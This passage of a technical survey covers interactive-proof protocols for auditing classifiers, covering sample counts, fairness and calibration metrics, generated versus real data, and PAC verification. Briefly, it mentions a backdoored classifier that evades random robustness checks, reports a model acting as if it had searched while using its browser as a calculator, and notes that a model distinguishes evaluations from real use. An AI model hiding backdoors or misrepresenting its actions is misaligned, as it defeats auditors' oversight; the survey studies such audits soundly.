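In the subprotocol in step 4, the prover splits the sample in half and states how many ones each half contains. The verifier checks that the two counts add up to W, then picks one half at random. They repeat this process on the chosen half until a single position is left, and the verifier looks up that position to check its claimed score of 0 or 1. The prover does no further lookups because it already knows every entry in the sample.

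Suppose the sampled entries are 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, and the prover claims three ones when there are two. The prover has to divide the three between the halves, say as 2 and 1, although each half contains a single one. The verifier continues in the left half with probability 1/2, and the prover then has to divide the 2 between the pairs (0, 1) and (0, 0), say as 1 and 1. The verifier continues with the pair (0, 0) with probability 1/2, and the prover then has to claim that one of these two entries is a one. The verifier picks that entry with probability 1/2 and finds a zero.

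The chance of catching the lie is 1/8, equal to the error in the claimed share of ones. The prover can't lower this chance. If it splits the claimed count of three as 3 and 0, the left half is off by two and the right half by one, and the chance of being caught rises to 3/8. In general, if the claimed share of ones is off by Δ, one descent ends at a false score with probability at least Δ, because the sizes of the errors in the parts add up to at least the error in the whole, even when those errors partly cancel. When Δ is above g/4, the verifier needs O(1/g) descents, with one lookup in each. The parties can run all the descents in parallel, so the protocol takes O(log(1/g)) rounds.

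Each descent involves about log₂(m) counts of at most log₂(m) bits, which gives a total communication of

O(log²(1/g)/g + log n) bits.

At g = 0.02 the saving is slight. A descent through 60,000 positions has 16 levels and takes about 140 bits, so 360 descents take about 50,000 bits, while spot-checking would need 60,000 bits for the scores. At g = 0.002 the descents take about 1 million bits and spot-checking about 6 million. Even 6 million bits are less than a megabyte, so the reduction in data transfer between a company and an auditor would not justify the more complicated protocol. The descent protocol is mainly of theoretical interest, and it completes the protocol for generated inputs described below.

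The number of rounds can be reduced to a fixed r, but communication then grows to about 1/g^(1+2/r), again up to logarithmic factors. In a one-round version, the sample is arranged in rows, the prover reports a count for every row, and the verifier rechecks some of the rows in full. Both the verifier's lookups and the communication are then of order 1/g^(4/3). Spot-checking also takes one round and needs fewer lookups, so this version is useful only if the length of the prover's message matters more than the number of lookups.

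### What the earlier protocol cost the prover

The splitting idea appeared earlier in *Doubly Sub-Linear Interactive Proofs of Proximity*, where Amir, Goldreich and Rothblum (2025) gave the first protocol for counting ones in which the honest prover also reads only a small part of the table. They treat the non-tolerant case, ε_c = 0, and write ε for the distance beyond which the verifier must reject.

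In Amir and colleagues' protocol, the parties split the entire table instead of a sample. The honest prover can't count the ones in a block with billions of entries, so it estimates them by sampling the block. The estimates don't add up exactly, so the verifier has to allow a small discrepancy at every level, which a cheating prover can exploit. To stop the discrepancies from adding up to ε over r levels, they limit each one to ε/(3r).

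This precision makes the prover's work expensive. One estimate takes on the order of r²/ε² lookups, and the prover makes new estimates for every block at every level, in each of the O(1/ε) repetitions. The total is

Õ(n^(1/r) · r³ / ε³).

The verifier still makes only O(1/ε) lookups. For a model that takes 64 bits as input, with 64 levels of halving and ε = 0.02, the prover makes about 66 billion lookups in total, even if we set the hidden constants to 1 and drop the logarithmic factors, while Sample-And-Verify needs 60,000.

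Amir and colleagues asked whether the cubic dependence on 1/ε could become quadratic. Couteau and colleagues achieve this by sampling before splitting instead of after. The prover needs only a single sample, and every count it reports after that is exact.

Amir and colleagues also sample inputs and spot-check the prover's answers, but for a different problem. Their verifier tests whether a function f from the numbers 1 to n to themselves is a permutation, meaning that no two inputs have the same output. The verifier sends the prover a random set of inputs, the prover returns their outputs, and the verifier rejects if two outputs coincide. It then recomputes a few of the outputs. If f is far from a permutation, a large enough sample contains many collisions, and the prover has to lie about all of them to avoid rejection.

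An unaided tester needs about √(n/ε) queries. As with averages, the verifier can make fewer if the prover makes more. For any a between 0 and 0.5, the verifier can use (n/ε)^(0.5−a) queries if the prover uses (n/ε)^(0.5+a). For n = 1 million, ε = 0.01 and a = 1/8, ignoring constants, the verifier makes 1,000 queries and the prover makes 100,000, compared with 10,000 for an unaided tester.

### Inputs that the auditor can only sample

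A classifier's real inputs aren't listed in a table, so the auditor has to sample them. With black-box sampling, the auditor can collect fresh images but can't choose or reproduce them. The black-box protocol of Couteau and colleagues therefore begins like spot-checking, with the auditor drawing m images and sending them all to the company. The company scores them and returns only the number W of errors. The auditor rejects if W/m differs from σ by more than ε_c + g/2. Otherwise, the parties check W with the splitting subprotocol.

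The proof repeats the argument for spot-checking in letters. Let Ȳ be the true average score in the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, Ȳ is within g/4 of μ except with probability δ. This depends only on the auditor's draws, so the company can't influence it. If the claim is false, μ is more than ε_f away from σ, while a company that has passed the first check reported a W/m within ε_c + g/2 of σ. The reported and the true average therefore differ by more than

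ε_f − g/4 − (ε_c + g/2) = g/4,

and the subprotocol catches a discrepancy of this size except with probability δ. The total error is at most 2δ, or 1/3 for δ = 1/6.

| Resource | Auditor | Honest company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samples drawn | O(1/g²) | none |
| Evaluations | O(1/g) | O(1/g²) |

The company's shorter answer saves little communication in this setting, because the auditor has to send all the images. Even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels takes 784 bits, so 49,700 of them take about 39 million bits, and the scores that spot-checking returns would add about 0.1%. For real-world data, an auditor might as well use plain spot-checking. Couteau and colleagues call the saving minor and leave open whether another protocol could avoid sending the whole sample.

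The protocol separates collecting an input from judging the output. This is useful when, for example, images are easy to get from a hospital archive but each diagnosis takes an expert five minutes, so it makes sense to collect many images and judge few. The prover doesn't help when collection is the harder part, for example because each record requires a patient's consent.

### Why interaction does not save samples

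Couteau and colleagues prove that, with black-box sampling, no protocol can reduce the number of images the auditor has to collect below order 1/g², even if the company describes the distribution. The exception is when the average is near 0 or 1.

Their proof uses the simplest possible case. The input is a single bit and its score is the bit itself, so evaluation is trivial and only the distribution is in doubt. Compare two situations:

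- The bit is 1 with probability σ + ε_c. The claim is close enough to the truth that the verifier has to accept.
- The bit is 1 with probability σ + ε_c + 2g. This is more than ε_f away from σ, so the verifier has to reject.

When the claim is false, a cheating prover can run the honest prover's program on made-up samples, each a bit that is 1 with probability σ + ε_c. Its messages then have the same distribution as they would if the claim were true. The verifier can detect that the claim is false only from its own samples, just as it would without a prover.

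Those samples are tosses of one of two biased coins whose probabilities differ by 2g. If both probabilities lie between α and 1 − α, the total variation distance between s tosses of one coin and s tosses of the other is at most

g · √(2s / (α(1 − α))).

A verifier whose errors are at most 2δ accepts in one case with probability at least 1 − 2δ and in the other with probability at most 2δ, so the distance has to be at least 1 − 4δ. Solving for s gives

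s ≥ α(1 − α)(1 − 4δ)² / (2g²).

The bound holds for any number of rounds, evaluations and messages, even if the honest prover can draw arbitrarily many samples.

The result shows that halving the gap eventually quadruples the number of samples needed, whatever the company offers to do. This doesn't mean an auditor has to collect 49,700 images, because for the 5% claim the two probabilities are 0.06 and 0.10, and with δ = 1/6 the formula requires only 8 samples. For some other distribution properties, interaction does reduce the verifier's samples below what testing needs. Goldreich and Rothblum present examples in *On doubly-sublinear interactive proofs for distributions*, where the honest prover also uses fewer samples than it would need to learn the distribution.

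### How few evaluations are possible

A similar imitation argument gives a lower bound on the number of evaluations the verifier needs. Suppose a share ½ + ε_c of a table's entries are ones, and the prover claims that the share is ½. Changing randomly chosen zeros to ones until the share has risen by 3g/2 makes the claim wrong by more than ε_f. If a cheating prover answers as the honest prover would for the original table, the verifier cannot detect the change unless it looks up one of the changed entries.

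At least a quarter of the original entries are zeros (the theorem assumes ε_f ≤ 1/4), so each lookup hits a changed entry with probability at most 6g. The verifier must accept the original table with probability at least 2/3 and the altered one with probability at most 1/3, so it needs at least 1/(18g) lookups. At g = 0.02 this bound is 3 lookups, again far below the number the protocols use, but both are of order 1/g.

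The honest prover can take over most of the lookups from the verifier, but the total does not shrink. A tester without a prover could run both parties' programs and make all the lookups itself. The two parties together therefore need at least as many lookups as testing without a prover requires, which is Ω(1/g²) in this setting.

### Claims close to 0 or 1

The lower bound on samples assumes that the probabilities in question stay away from 0 and 1, and this assumption is necessary. Suppose the company claims that its classifier never errs, with σ = 0 and ε_c = 0. The auditor can draw s images, score them all and accept only if it finds no error. A perfect classifier always passes. A classifier with an error rate above g passes with probability at most (1 − g)^s, which is below e^(−gs), so

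s = ln(1/δ) / g

evaluations keep the error below δ. For g = 0.02 and δ = 1/3, that is 55 images, with no prover at all.

Detecting a difference of g takes fewer samples when the average score is near 0, because scores hardly vary there. In the middle of the range, random fluctuation can hide a difference of g unless the sample is of order 1/g². When the claim is that there are no errors, a single error refutes it. The case near 0 is more relevant to safety claims, since a developer will usually claim that harmful outputs are very rare. An auditor working alone needs about 11,000 evaluations to distinguish a rate of zero from a rate above one in 10,000 with error probability 1/3. A prover could at best reduce this by a constant factor.

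If the claimed rate is small but positive, how much the prover helps depends on how the rate compares with the gap. When the auditor needs to distinguish "at most one in 10,000" from "at least two in 10,000", the gap is about as large as the rate, and the prover still helps little. The prover becomes useful when the auditor wants to know a small rate to within a few percent of its value.

### Why an honest company can fail

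The protocols in this section lack perfect completeness, the guarantee in many interactive proofs that an honest prover with a true claim always succeeds. For example, a company that truthfully claims an error rate of exactly 5% still fails if the sample happens to contain far too many errors.

No better protocol can remove this risk while both parties read only a small part of the table. Suppose there were one, for a share σ of ones that stays away from 0 and 1, and let a single tester run both parties' programs. By assumption the tester never rejects a table in which the share is exactly σ. Run it on a table of zeros only, and suppose that this table is far enough from σ that the tester has to reject it with some probability. Take a run that rejects. It has looked at a few entries and found a zero each time. Now put ones into the entries it did not look at, until their share in the table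 is exactly σ. The same run on this new table finds the same zeros and rejects again, although the claim is true, which contradicts the assumption. (If the table of zeros is too close to σ, the argument uses a table of ones.)

Perfect completeness therefore requires the verifier and honest prover together to read a constant fraction of the table. Amir and colleagues had already noted that their verifiers would always accept a true claim if the honest prover could read everything, and that they can reject one because it can't. For the 5% claim, this unavoidable risk is tiny in practice. Even a company with an error rate of 6%, at the edge of what the auditor has to accept, would fail step 3 only if errors occurred on more than 7% of 49,700 images, which is more than nine standard deviations above the expected number.

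### Generated inputs and chosen seeds

With chosen-randomness sampling, the auditor no longer needs 1/g² samples. Let G be a generator that turns a seed r of R bits into an input, and define

z(r) = f(G(r)).

The values of z form a table with 2^R entries, one for each seed. A uniformly random seed produces an input distributed according to D, so the share of ones in the table is exactly μ. The claim about an average over an unknown distribution is therefore equivalent to a claim about how many seeds lead to an error, and the parties can run Sample-And-Verify on the table. Looking up an entry requires running the generator once and evaluating its output once.

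For the 5% claim on synthetic images, the protocol runs like this:

1. The auditor sends α and β, which determine 60,000 seeds.
2. The company generates the 60,000 images, scores the classifier's output on each and reports the number of errors.
3. The auditor checks that the reported rate is between 3.5% and 6.5%.
4. In each of about 360 descents, the company splits its count until a single seed is left. The auditor runs the generator on that seed, scores the output and compares the score with the company's.

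The auditor makes O(1/g) generator calls and O(1/g) evaluations, and the company makes O(1/g²) of each. With 256-bit seeds, α and β take 512 bits, while sending small black-and-white images would take 39 million. The total communication is O(R) + Õ(1/g). Sample-And-Verify's shorter answer does matter in theory here, because the list of scores would be by far the longest message in spot-checking.

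The lower bound on samples does not apply when the verifier can run the generator. In the black-box setting, a lying prover could invent samples from a different distribution, and the verifier could not check where they came from. With a generator, each seed has one correct score, so the verifier can detect a misreported score by running the generator on the same seed. A prover that pretends the generator is a different one gives wrong answers on a share of the seeds proportional to g, so O(1/g) checks are enough to find a wrong answer.

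This argument requires the parties to fix the generator, the model and the scoring rule before the auditor picks α and β. As before, the verdict covers only generated images.

The benefit of making fewer generator calls depends on how long each call takes. An image generator may take a second per image, so generating 60,000 images takes about 17 hours of unattended computing, which is a minor burden compared with obtaining expert judgments. If each input requires an hour-long simulation, the auditor can feasibly do 360 runs but not 60,000. However, the comparison with an unaided auditor is the same as before, because an auditor working alone can also use the generator and would need only 250 runs and 250 evaluations for the 5% claim with a gap of 0.02.

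## Accuracy, fairness, calibration and robustness as averages

The protocols for averages work with any fixed rule that gives each record a score of 0 or 1. A record contains an input, the model's output and whatever else the rule needs, such as the correct answer or the person's age group. If the rule scores 1 when a reviewer judges a chatbot's answer harmful, the average is the rate of harmful answers. Couteau and colleagues show that many standard audit metrics are either one such average or a simple combination of a few.

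Most fairness metrics compare rates within groups. Take a bank's loan classifier and two groups of applicants, A and B. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the classifier to approve the same share of each group. The approval rate in group B is

Pr[approved | B] = Pr[approved and in B] / Pr[in B],

and both probabilities on the right are averages over all applicants. Two groups therefore need four averages. The other claims in the table work in a similar way.

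| Claim | What the verifier checks | Averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Share of wrong outputs | 1 |
| Harmlessness | Share of outputs judged harmful | 1 |
| Demographic parity | Approval rate in each group | 4 |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rate in each group among applicants who would repay | 4 |
| Equalized odds | The same, and also among applicants who would default | 8 |
| Calibration in a bin | Average outcome against average predicted probability | 2 |
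| Average-case robustness | Share of predictions that change under a random perturbation | 1 |

Each average needs its own proof, and the error probabilities add up. To keep the total error of four proofs below 1/3, the verifier has to repeat each one until its error is below 1/12.

The auditor must also decide how to measure unfairness. Approval rates of 60% and 52% differ by 8 percentage points, and so do rates of 10% and 2%. But the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.87 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second. Couteau and colleagues leave this choice open because it is a question of values.

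A model can also satisfy a fairness metric and still cause harm. Suppose the bank approves 52% of applicants in each group, but selects them carefully in group A and at random in group B. Demographic parity holds, although reliable borrowers in group B are approved much less often than those in group A. The auditor could detect this by testing equal opportunity, but would need to know who would have repaid, and a bank never observes that for the applicants it rejects.

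### Calibration and graded scores

A model that outputs probabilities is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 70%, the event happens 70% of the time. Auditors usually group nearby probabilities into bins. Suppose a hospital's network predicts a risk of complications between 0.7 and 0.8 for 10% of patients. The verifier checks two averages over all patients, with everyone outside the bin scoring 0:

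- the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has complications and 0 otherwise
- the predicted risk

If these averages are 0.060 and 0.075, then 60% of the patients in the bin had complications, while the network predicted 75% on average. To detect a discrepancy of 5 percentage points in this bin, the verifier has to estimate the difference between the two averages to within 0.005.

Predicted risks can be fractions, so Couteau and colleagues use a random threshold to convert them to zeros and ones. If all scores are multiples of 1/K, they draw a whole number j from 1 to K at random for each record and replace its score s with 1 if j ≤ K·s and with 0 otherwise. With K = 4, a score of 0.75 becomes 1 when j is 1, 2 or 3, which happens with probability 0.75. The average of the new scores over records and thresholds therefore equals the average of the original scores. The same method works for ratings,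 such as how useful reviewers find a chatbot's answers.

The conversion adds noise. If every answer is rated 0.5, the ratings do not vary, but after the conversion they vary as much as coin tosses. An auditor working alone would do better to average the ratings directly.

### Robustness to random changes

For average-case robustness, each record pairs an input with a randomly perturbed copy, and the score is 1 if the model's predictions on the two differ. Computing the score requires only two runs of the model, with no correct label or human judgment, so an auditor can often do it without a prover.

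The result depends on how the generator perturbs the inputs and does not cover the worst perturbation. The backdoored loan classifier that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe would pass easily, because random changes almost never produce the valid signature that triggers the backdoor.

All the averages in the table have this limitation. A verified rate of harmful answers below one in 10,000 does not limit how harmful the worst answer is, or how easily an attacker can obtain it.

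### Small groups

Dividing by a small group's share magnifies errors. Let c be the share of inputs in the group, a the share that are both in the group and approved, and r = a/c the approval rate in the group. Suppose the verifier has confirmed values a′ and c′ that are each within e of the truth. Since a = r·c,

a′/c′ − r = [(a′ − a) − r·(c′ − c)] / c′.

Each difference in the brackets is at most e in size, and c′ is at least c − e. Therefore

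|a′/c′ − r| ≤ (1 + r)·e / (c − e) ≤ 2e / (c − e).

With e = 0.001, the approval rate of a group that makes up half the population is off by at most 0.004. For a group that makes up 2%, the error can be as large as 0.105.

Suppose the auditor wants to verify the approval rate of this 2% group with a tolerance of 0.05. If the auditor knows the group's share exactly, only the error in a matters, and the tolerance on a is 0.02 · 0.05 = 0.001. Then 1/g² grows from 400 to 1,000,000. With constants included, the company's sample for spot-checking grows from about 8,000 inputs to about 20 million, and the auditor's checks grow from about 140 to about 7,200. If the parties must also verify the group's share, the tolerance shrinks further. At an approval rate of 52%, e must be below about 0.00064, and 1/e² is about 2.5 million.

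The general formula gives 1,000,000 samples, but nobody has proved that an audit needs this many. As before, when the average is close to 0, as it is here (at most 0.02), Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of samples needed and the lower bound on that number is weak.

Sampling directly from the group avoids most of this work. The auditor draws inputs from the whole population, discards everyone outside the group and passes on the rest. The average score of the remaining records is the group's approval rate, so the tolerance is 0.05 again and 1/g² is 400. Finding 400 group members takes about 20,000 draws, but only the 400 need scoring. If a generator can produce members of the group on request, the parties don't have to discard anything.

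This saves scoring work only if the auditor can see group membership before scoring. For equal opportunity, the relevant group is the people in B who would repay, so the auditor needs each person's label to know whether they belong to it.

Existing audits face the same problem. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, lets an auditor exclude a group that makes up less than 2% of the data from the comparison of selection rates. According to the National Law Review, the auditor must still publish the group's size and selection rate and justify the exclusion.

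For very small groups, even the most extreme result may not be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how high a group's rejection rate must be, given the group's size, to count as statistical evidence of a disadvantage. For example, if a model rejects half of all applicants, it will reject all four members of a group by chance about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

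*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports an experiment in which a statistical test detected a planted gap of 15 percentage points in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members, and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a group without a detected gap as unresolved, because a small sample can't rule out a gap. A prover doesn't solve this problem, since it can take over the scoring but can't supply more members of the group.

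### One audit set for many auditors

With generated inputs, the company can do its evaluations once and let many auditors use them. Couteau and colleagues describe this procedure:

1. The parties fix the generator, the model, the scoring rules, the audit parameters and a method for turning a public value into seeds.
2. A value that nobody could predict or influence, such as the result of a particular lottery, then determines m seeds.
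3. The company generates the m inputs, runs the model on them and scores the outputs.
4. Any auditor can reconstruct the same inputs and verify a claim about them with O(1/g) evaluations.

For k criteria, it is enough to use

m = 8 · ln(2k/δ) / g²

seeds. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample average for any one criterion is then off by more than g/4 with probability at most δ/k. The probability that this happens for at least one of the k criteria is at most δ.

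The number of criteria has little effect on the size of the audit set. For g = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, one criterion takes about 106,000 inputs and 100 criteria take about 198,000. (Demographic parity counts as four criteria.) A small δ makes sense because all the auditors share the sample, so an unlucky draw would mislead all of them. The company runs the model only once per input, but it must score the outputs separately for each criterion. If people do the scoring, 100 criteria require nearly 20 million judgments.

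The public value determines only the inputs. Each auditor must still choose its spot checks privately, after the company has committed to its answers.

Reuse makes the company's work easier to justify, but the total work falls only when there are many auditors. In the version of the 5% audit that takes less work, the company scores 10,000 images and each auditor scores 115, instead of 250 when working alone. Each auditor saves 135 evaluations, so the total is lower only if at least 75 auditors use the set. With fewer auditors, the audit may still be worthwhile if the company, which benefits from the certificate, pays for the extra work.

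The procedure doesn't work for collected data, because nobody can regenerate such data from a seed. If the company supplies 50,000 hospital scans, it can leave out the difficult ones and still report every score truthfully. Selecting scans from an archive by lottery doesn't show that the archive is complete. If one auditor collects the scans and publishes them, the others have to trust that auditor, which Couteau and colleagues consider a much less reasonable assumption than trusting a public random value. Without a trusted collector, each auditor has to collect its own sample of order 1/g² scans, and the company has to score every sample.

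### How well generated data predict real performance

A claim verified on generated inputs carries over to deployment with an extra error of at most τ, the total variation distance between the generated and deployment distributions. If a group's share of the generated data is β > τ, a rate within that group changes by at most 2τ/(β − τ), by the same argument as for small groups, with τ in place of e.

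A generator that is good enough for estimating an overall error rate can therefore be useless for a small group. With τ = 0.02, the overall rate changes by at most 2 percentage points, but the generator could get every member wrong in a group that makes up 2% of the distribution. Even with τ = 0.001, that group's rate could be off by 5 percentage points if the whole discrepancy falls within it.

Auditors can't determine τ by inspecting the generator. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) similarly argues that one can't tell from a simulator's output alone whether the data will be useful for training, so some evaluation on real data is necessary. Researchers in several fields have compared results on generated and real data, with mixed findings.

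Some of the favourable evidence concerns fairness metrics. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) constructs test data for auditors who lack demographic information, such as loan applicants' race, and finds that fairness metrics on this data closely match those on real data. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025), which uses synthetic data designed to protect individuals' privacy, reports average differences below 0.1 and calls this a good approximation. But 0.1 is twice the tolerance in the loan example, so this result alone wouldn't justify using such data for that audit.

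Generated data can improve estimates for small groups. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) train a generative model on a real test set and use it to produce more members of a small group. On tabular data, this gave more accurate estimates of a model's performance on minority groups than the few real records alone, because the generator also learns from the rest of the population. But if the relation between features and outcomes differs in the small group, the generator may miss the difference, which an auditor looking for unequal treatment needs to know about.

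Simulated people have been less reliable. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a customer-service agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% when only the language model playing the customer changed. People then played the customer in 18 of the tasks. For participants in the United States, success rates with real and simulated customers differed by 15.1 percentage points on average across difficulty levels. The difference was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

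Part of the overall discrepancy may be due to chance, because the difficulty levels came from only five simulated runs per task. But Seshadri and colleagues compared both groups of speakers with the same simulated results, so chance in those runs doesn't easily explain why the simulation fits one group so much worse.

Generated tests can also favour particular models. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025), synthetic and human benchmarks ranked five language models quite differently in systems that retrieve documents before answering, and some of the rank correlations were negative. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) finds that synthetic tests of search systems often overestimate systems that use language models, and that GPT-4 as a judge favours systems similar to itself. A company that supplies both the model and the generator could benefit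 from this kind of bias without falsifying any scores.

The most direct evidence about deployment comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026). The researchers cut real ChatGPT conversations off after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next answer, and used the results to predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour after release. Across 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. However, for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

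The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned a behaviour in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The two rates still differ by only 0.03 percentage points, far less than the tolerance gap of 2 percentage points in the 5% audit. For rare harms, then, the total variation distance must be small compared with the rate itself. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the test software and the production software, and much less to changes in what users asked. They also note that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

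An outside auditor can't simply copy this method, because the conversations are collected data and OpenAI chooses which ones to include. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the test with WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average prediction was then off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. With a fixed public dataset, a lottery can select the audit set and every auditor can reconstruct it, so WildChat offers some of the advantages of a generator at the price of less accurate predictions. (A company could also train its model on the public conversations, which would make the audit too favourable.)

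The same experiments show how far ordinary test sets can be from deployment. Williams and colleagues asked a language model to tell evaluations from real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of conversations from each type of conventional evaluation as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The total variation distance between evaluation conversations and real ones is therefore at least about 0.93, which makes the bound for carrying an average over to deployment practically useless.

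The share of replayed conversations classified as tests was within a factor of 2.6 of the share for real ones, a difference of at most 9 percentage points. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the distance is small, because a better detector might find a larger difference.

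## Verifying a model against a class of functions

An average describes one model, but many claims relate a model to a class of functions. A bank might claim that its loan classifier is monotone in income, meaning that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. A vendor might claim that no model of a certain kind would do much better than the one on sale. Neither claim can be checked by scoring single records with a fixed rule, because whether a refusal breaks monotonicity depends on the classifier's outputs for other applications, and whether a model is close to the best depends on all the other models of that kind.

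### Membership in a class

Let N be the number of possible inputs, so that the classifier f is a table of N zeros and ones. A model that takes n bits has N = 2^n. The bank's claim is false by more than ε if every monotone function f′ satisfies

Pr[f(x) ≠ f′(x)] > ε, with x drawn from D,

where D is the distribution of the applications that the bank receives. Violations on applications that nobody submits do not count. The verifier does not know D and can only sample from it.

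In *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity*, Aaronson, Gur, Rajgopal and Rothblum construct an interactive proof for every property that a circuit of polynomial size and very low depth can decide from the complete table. Monotonicity qualifies, because a circuit can compare all neighbouring entries at once. For any q up to √N, the costs are:

- q + O(1/ε) queries and as many samples for the verifier
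- Õ(N/q + 1/ε) bits of communication, and about the same computing time for the verifier
- time polynomial in N for the honest prover, which may read the whole table

Their protocol builds on the one by Rothblum and colleagues for uniformly distributed inputs. The parties extend the table to a polynomial over a finite field, then interact to reduce the claim to a list of t values that this polynomial should take at t random points. A table outside the class matches all t values with probability at most 2^(−t). If the true table is far from the class, every table near it is outside the class. With t large enough, probably none of these nearby tables matches the list. The true table is then far from every table that matches, and a further protocol can detect this with few queries.

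This argument needs a limit on the number of nearby tables, and an unknown D removes that limit because entries for inputs that D never produces can change without affecting the distance. If D produces only log₂(N) of the inputs, for example, at least 2^N/N tables count as near, and t would have to be almost as large as N. Aaronson and colleagues therefore count only the tables that are near the true one under both D and the uniform distribution. Any table that matches the list is then far from the true one under at least one of the two distributions.

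Matching tables also differ from each other in many places, so at most one of them, say X′, is near the true table under the uniform distribution. X′ must be far from the true table under D, so O(1/ε) samples from D will probably include an input on which X′ is wrong. The verifier adds the sampled inputs and their true values to the list. X′ then no longer matches, so the parties can finish with the protocol for uniform inputs.

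With q = √N and ε at least 1/√N, all of the verifier's resource requirements are about √N. If a loan application fits into 40 bits, √N is about a million, which is feasible. For 64 bits, it is about 4.3 billion. For a black-and-white image of 784 pixels, it is 2^392, or about 10^118, and the honest prover's work is polynomial in N, which is 2^784.

No general protocol can do much better. Yael Kalai and Ron Rothblum showed in 2015, under a strong cryptographic assumption, that for some property the number of verifier queries times the number of bits communicated must be at least of order N, even for uniform inputs, so either the queries or the communication must be at least of order √N.

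Some properties can take the verifier far less work to check. If a property depends only on how many entries of the table are 1, O(1/ε) samples and O(log²(N)/ε) bits of communication are enough, and log₂(N) is only 784 for the images. Without a prover, some properties of this kind require almost N^(1/3) queries and samples. Low-degree polynomials are also easier to verify, because they allow the self-correction that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use against backdoors. The verifier can check the table under the uniform distribution, then draw O(1/ε) inputs from D and compare the table's entries with the corrected values.

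Other properties become much harder to verify when D is unknown. Aaronson and colleagues describe one that a tester can check with O(1/ε) queries on uniform inputs. If sufficiently strong pseudorandom generators exist, checking it for an unknown D and some fixed ε takes about √(εN) queries or bits of communication, even with a prover. For monotonicity, they leave open whether a prover can do better than the known lower bounds on distribution-free testing.

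### Being close to the best

The vendor's claim does not require the verifier to consider the whole table. In PAC verification, the protocol ends with the verifier either rejecting or outputting a model h. Goldwasser and colleagues define success through the inequality

L_D(h) ≤ α · L_D(H) + ε,

where L_D(H) is again the lowest error rate in the class H, and α is at least 1.

- Completeness: with the honest prover, the verifier outputs an h that satisfies the inequality with probability at least 1 − δ.
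- Soundness: whatever the prover does, the verifier outputs an h that violates the inequality with probability at most δ.

The vendor's claim corresponds to α = 1. Some protocols only achieve α = 2, which allows an error rate of 20% plus ε when the best function in the class has an error rate of 10%. Each sample from D is an input with its label, whereas Couteau and colleagues count inputs and scoring separately.

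As before, the verifier can easily estimate L_D(h) but not L_D(H). One function with a low error rate shows that L_D(H) is low, but no single function can show that it is high. If the verifier knows in advance that some function in the class makes almost no errors, it doesn't need to estimate L_D(H). It can estimate the model's error rate from O(1/ε²) samples and accept the model if that rate is small enough.

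Without that knowledge, the verifier could still find a good model itself. Learning a model within ε of the best takes Θ((d + log(1/δ))/ε²) samples, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. PAC verification is worthwhile if the verifier needs fewer samples than this, or samples that are easier to get.

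### Proving that every threshold errs

Suppose a hospital flags a patient as high-risk if a blood value between 0 and 1 is at least some threshold t. Say 13% of all patients have a value below 0.5 and develop complications, and another 13% have a value of at least 0.5 and do not. If t is 0.5 or lower, the hospital wrongly flags everyone in the second group, and if t is 0.5 or higher, it misses everyone in the first. Every threshold therefore misclassifies at least 13% of patients.

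Goldwasser and colleagues call such evidence a certificate of loss. The prover names two cut points a ≤ b and a share ℓ. The verifier draws samples to check that the share of patients who are below a and have complications is about ℓ, and that the share who are at or above b and have none is also about ℓ.

The certificate is not tight. A threshold of exactly 0.5 errs on both groups, which together make up 26% of patients, but the certificate does not rule out another threshold that errs on only 13%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that there is always a certificate for a lower bound of half the lowest error rate, which gives α = 2.

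For one threshold, the certificate saves no samples, because finding a good threshold takes no more samples than verifying one. It does save samples when the hospital has d groups of patients with a separate threshold for each. This class has VC dimension d, and its certificate consists of d pairs of cut points with their shares. Estimating each share separately would take at least about d samples. The verifier instead tests the whole list at once with an identity tester, an algorithm that decides whether samples come from a given distribution.

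An identity tester can work by counting coincidences, which are pairs of sampled patients in the same cell. If the prover's claim that patients are spread evenly over M cells is true, two random patients share a cell with probability 1/M. If the true distribution is at total variation distance λ from uniform, this probability is at least (1 + 4λ²)/M. A sample of s patients contains about s²/2 pairs, so the test needs a number of samples proportional to √M rather than M. With 10,000 cells, 1,000 patients produce about 50 coincidences if the claim is true.

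The verifier uses O(√d · log(d) · log(1/δ) / ε⁶) samples in total. Without a prover, even a tester that only has to distinguish a low L_D(H) from a high one needs at least about d/log(d) samples. But the verifier's sample count grows quickly as ε shrinks. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the verifier needs about 900 million samples, while learning takes 1 million. Goldwasser and colleagues believe that a better identity tester would reduce ε⁶ to ε².

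### A protocol for unions of intervals

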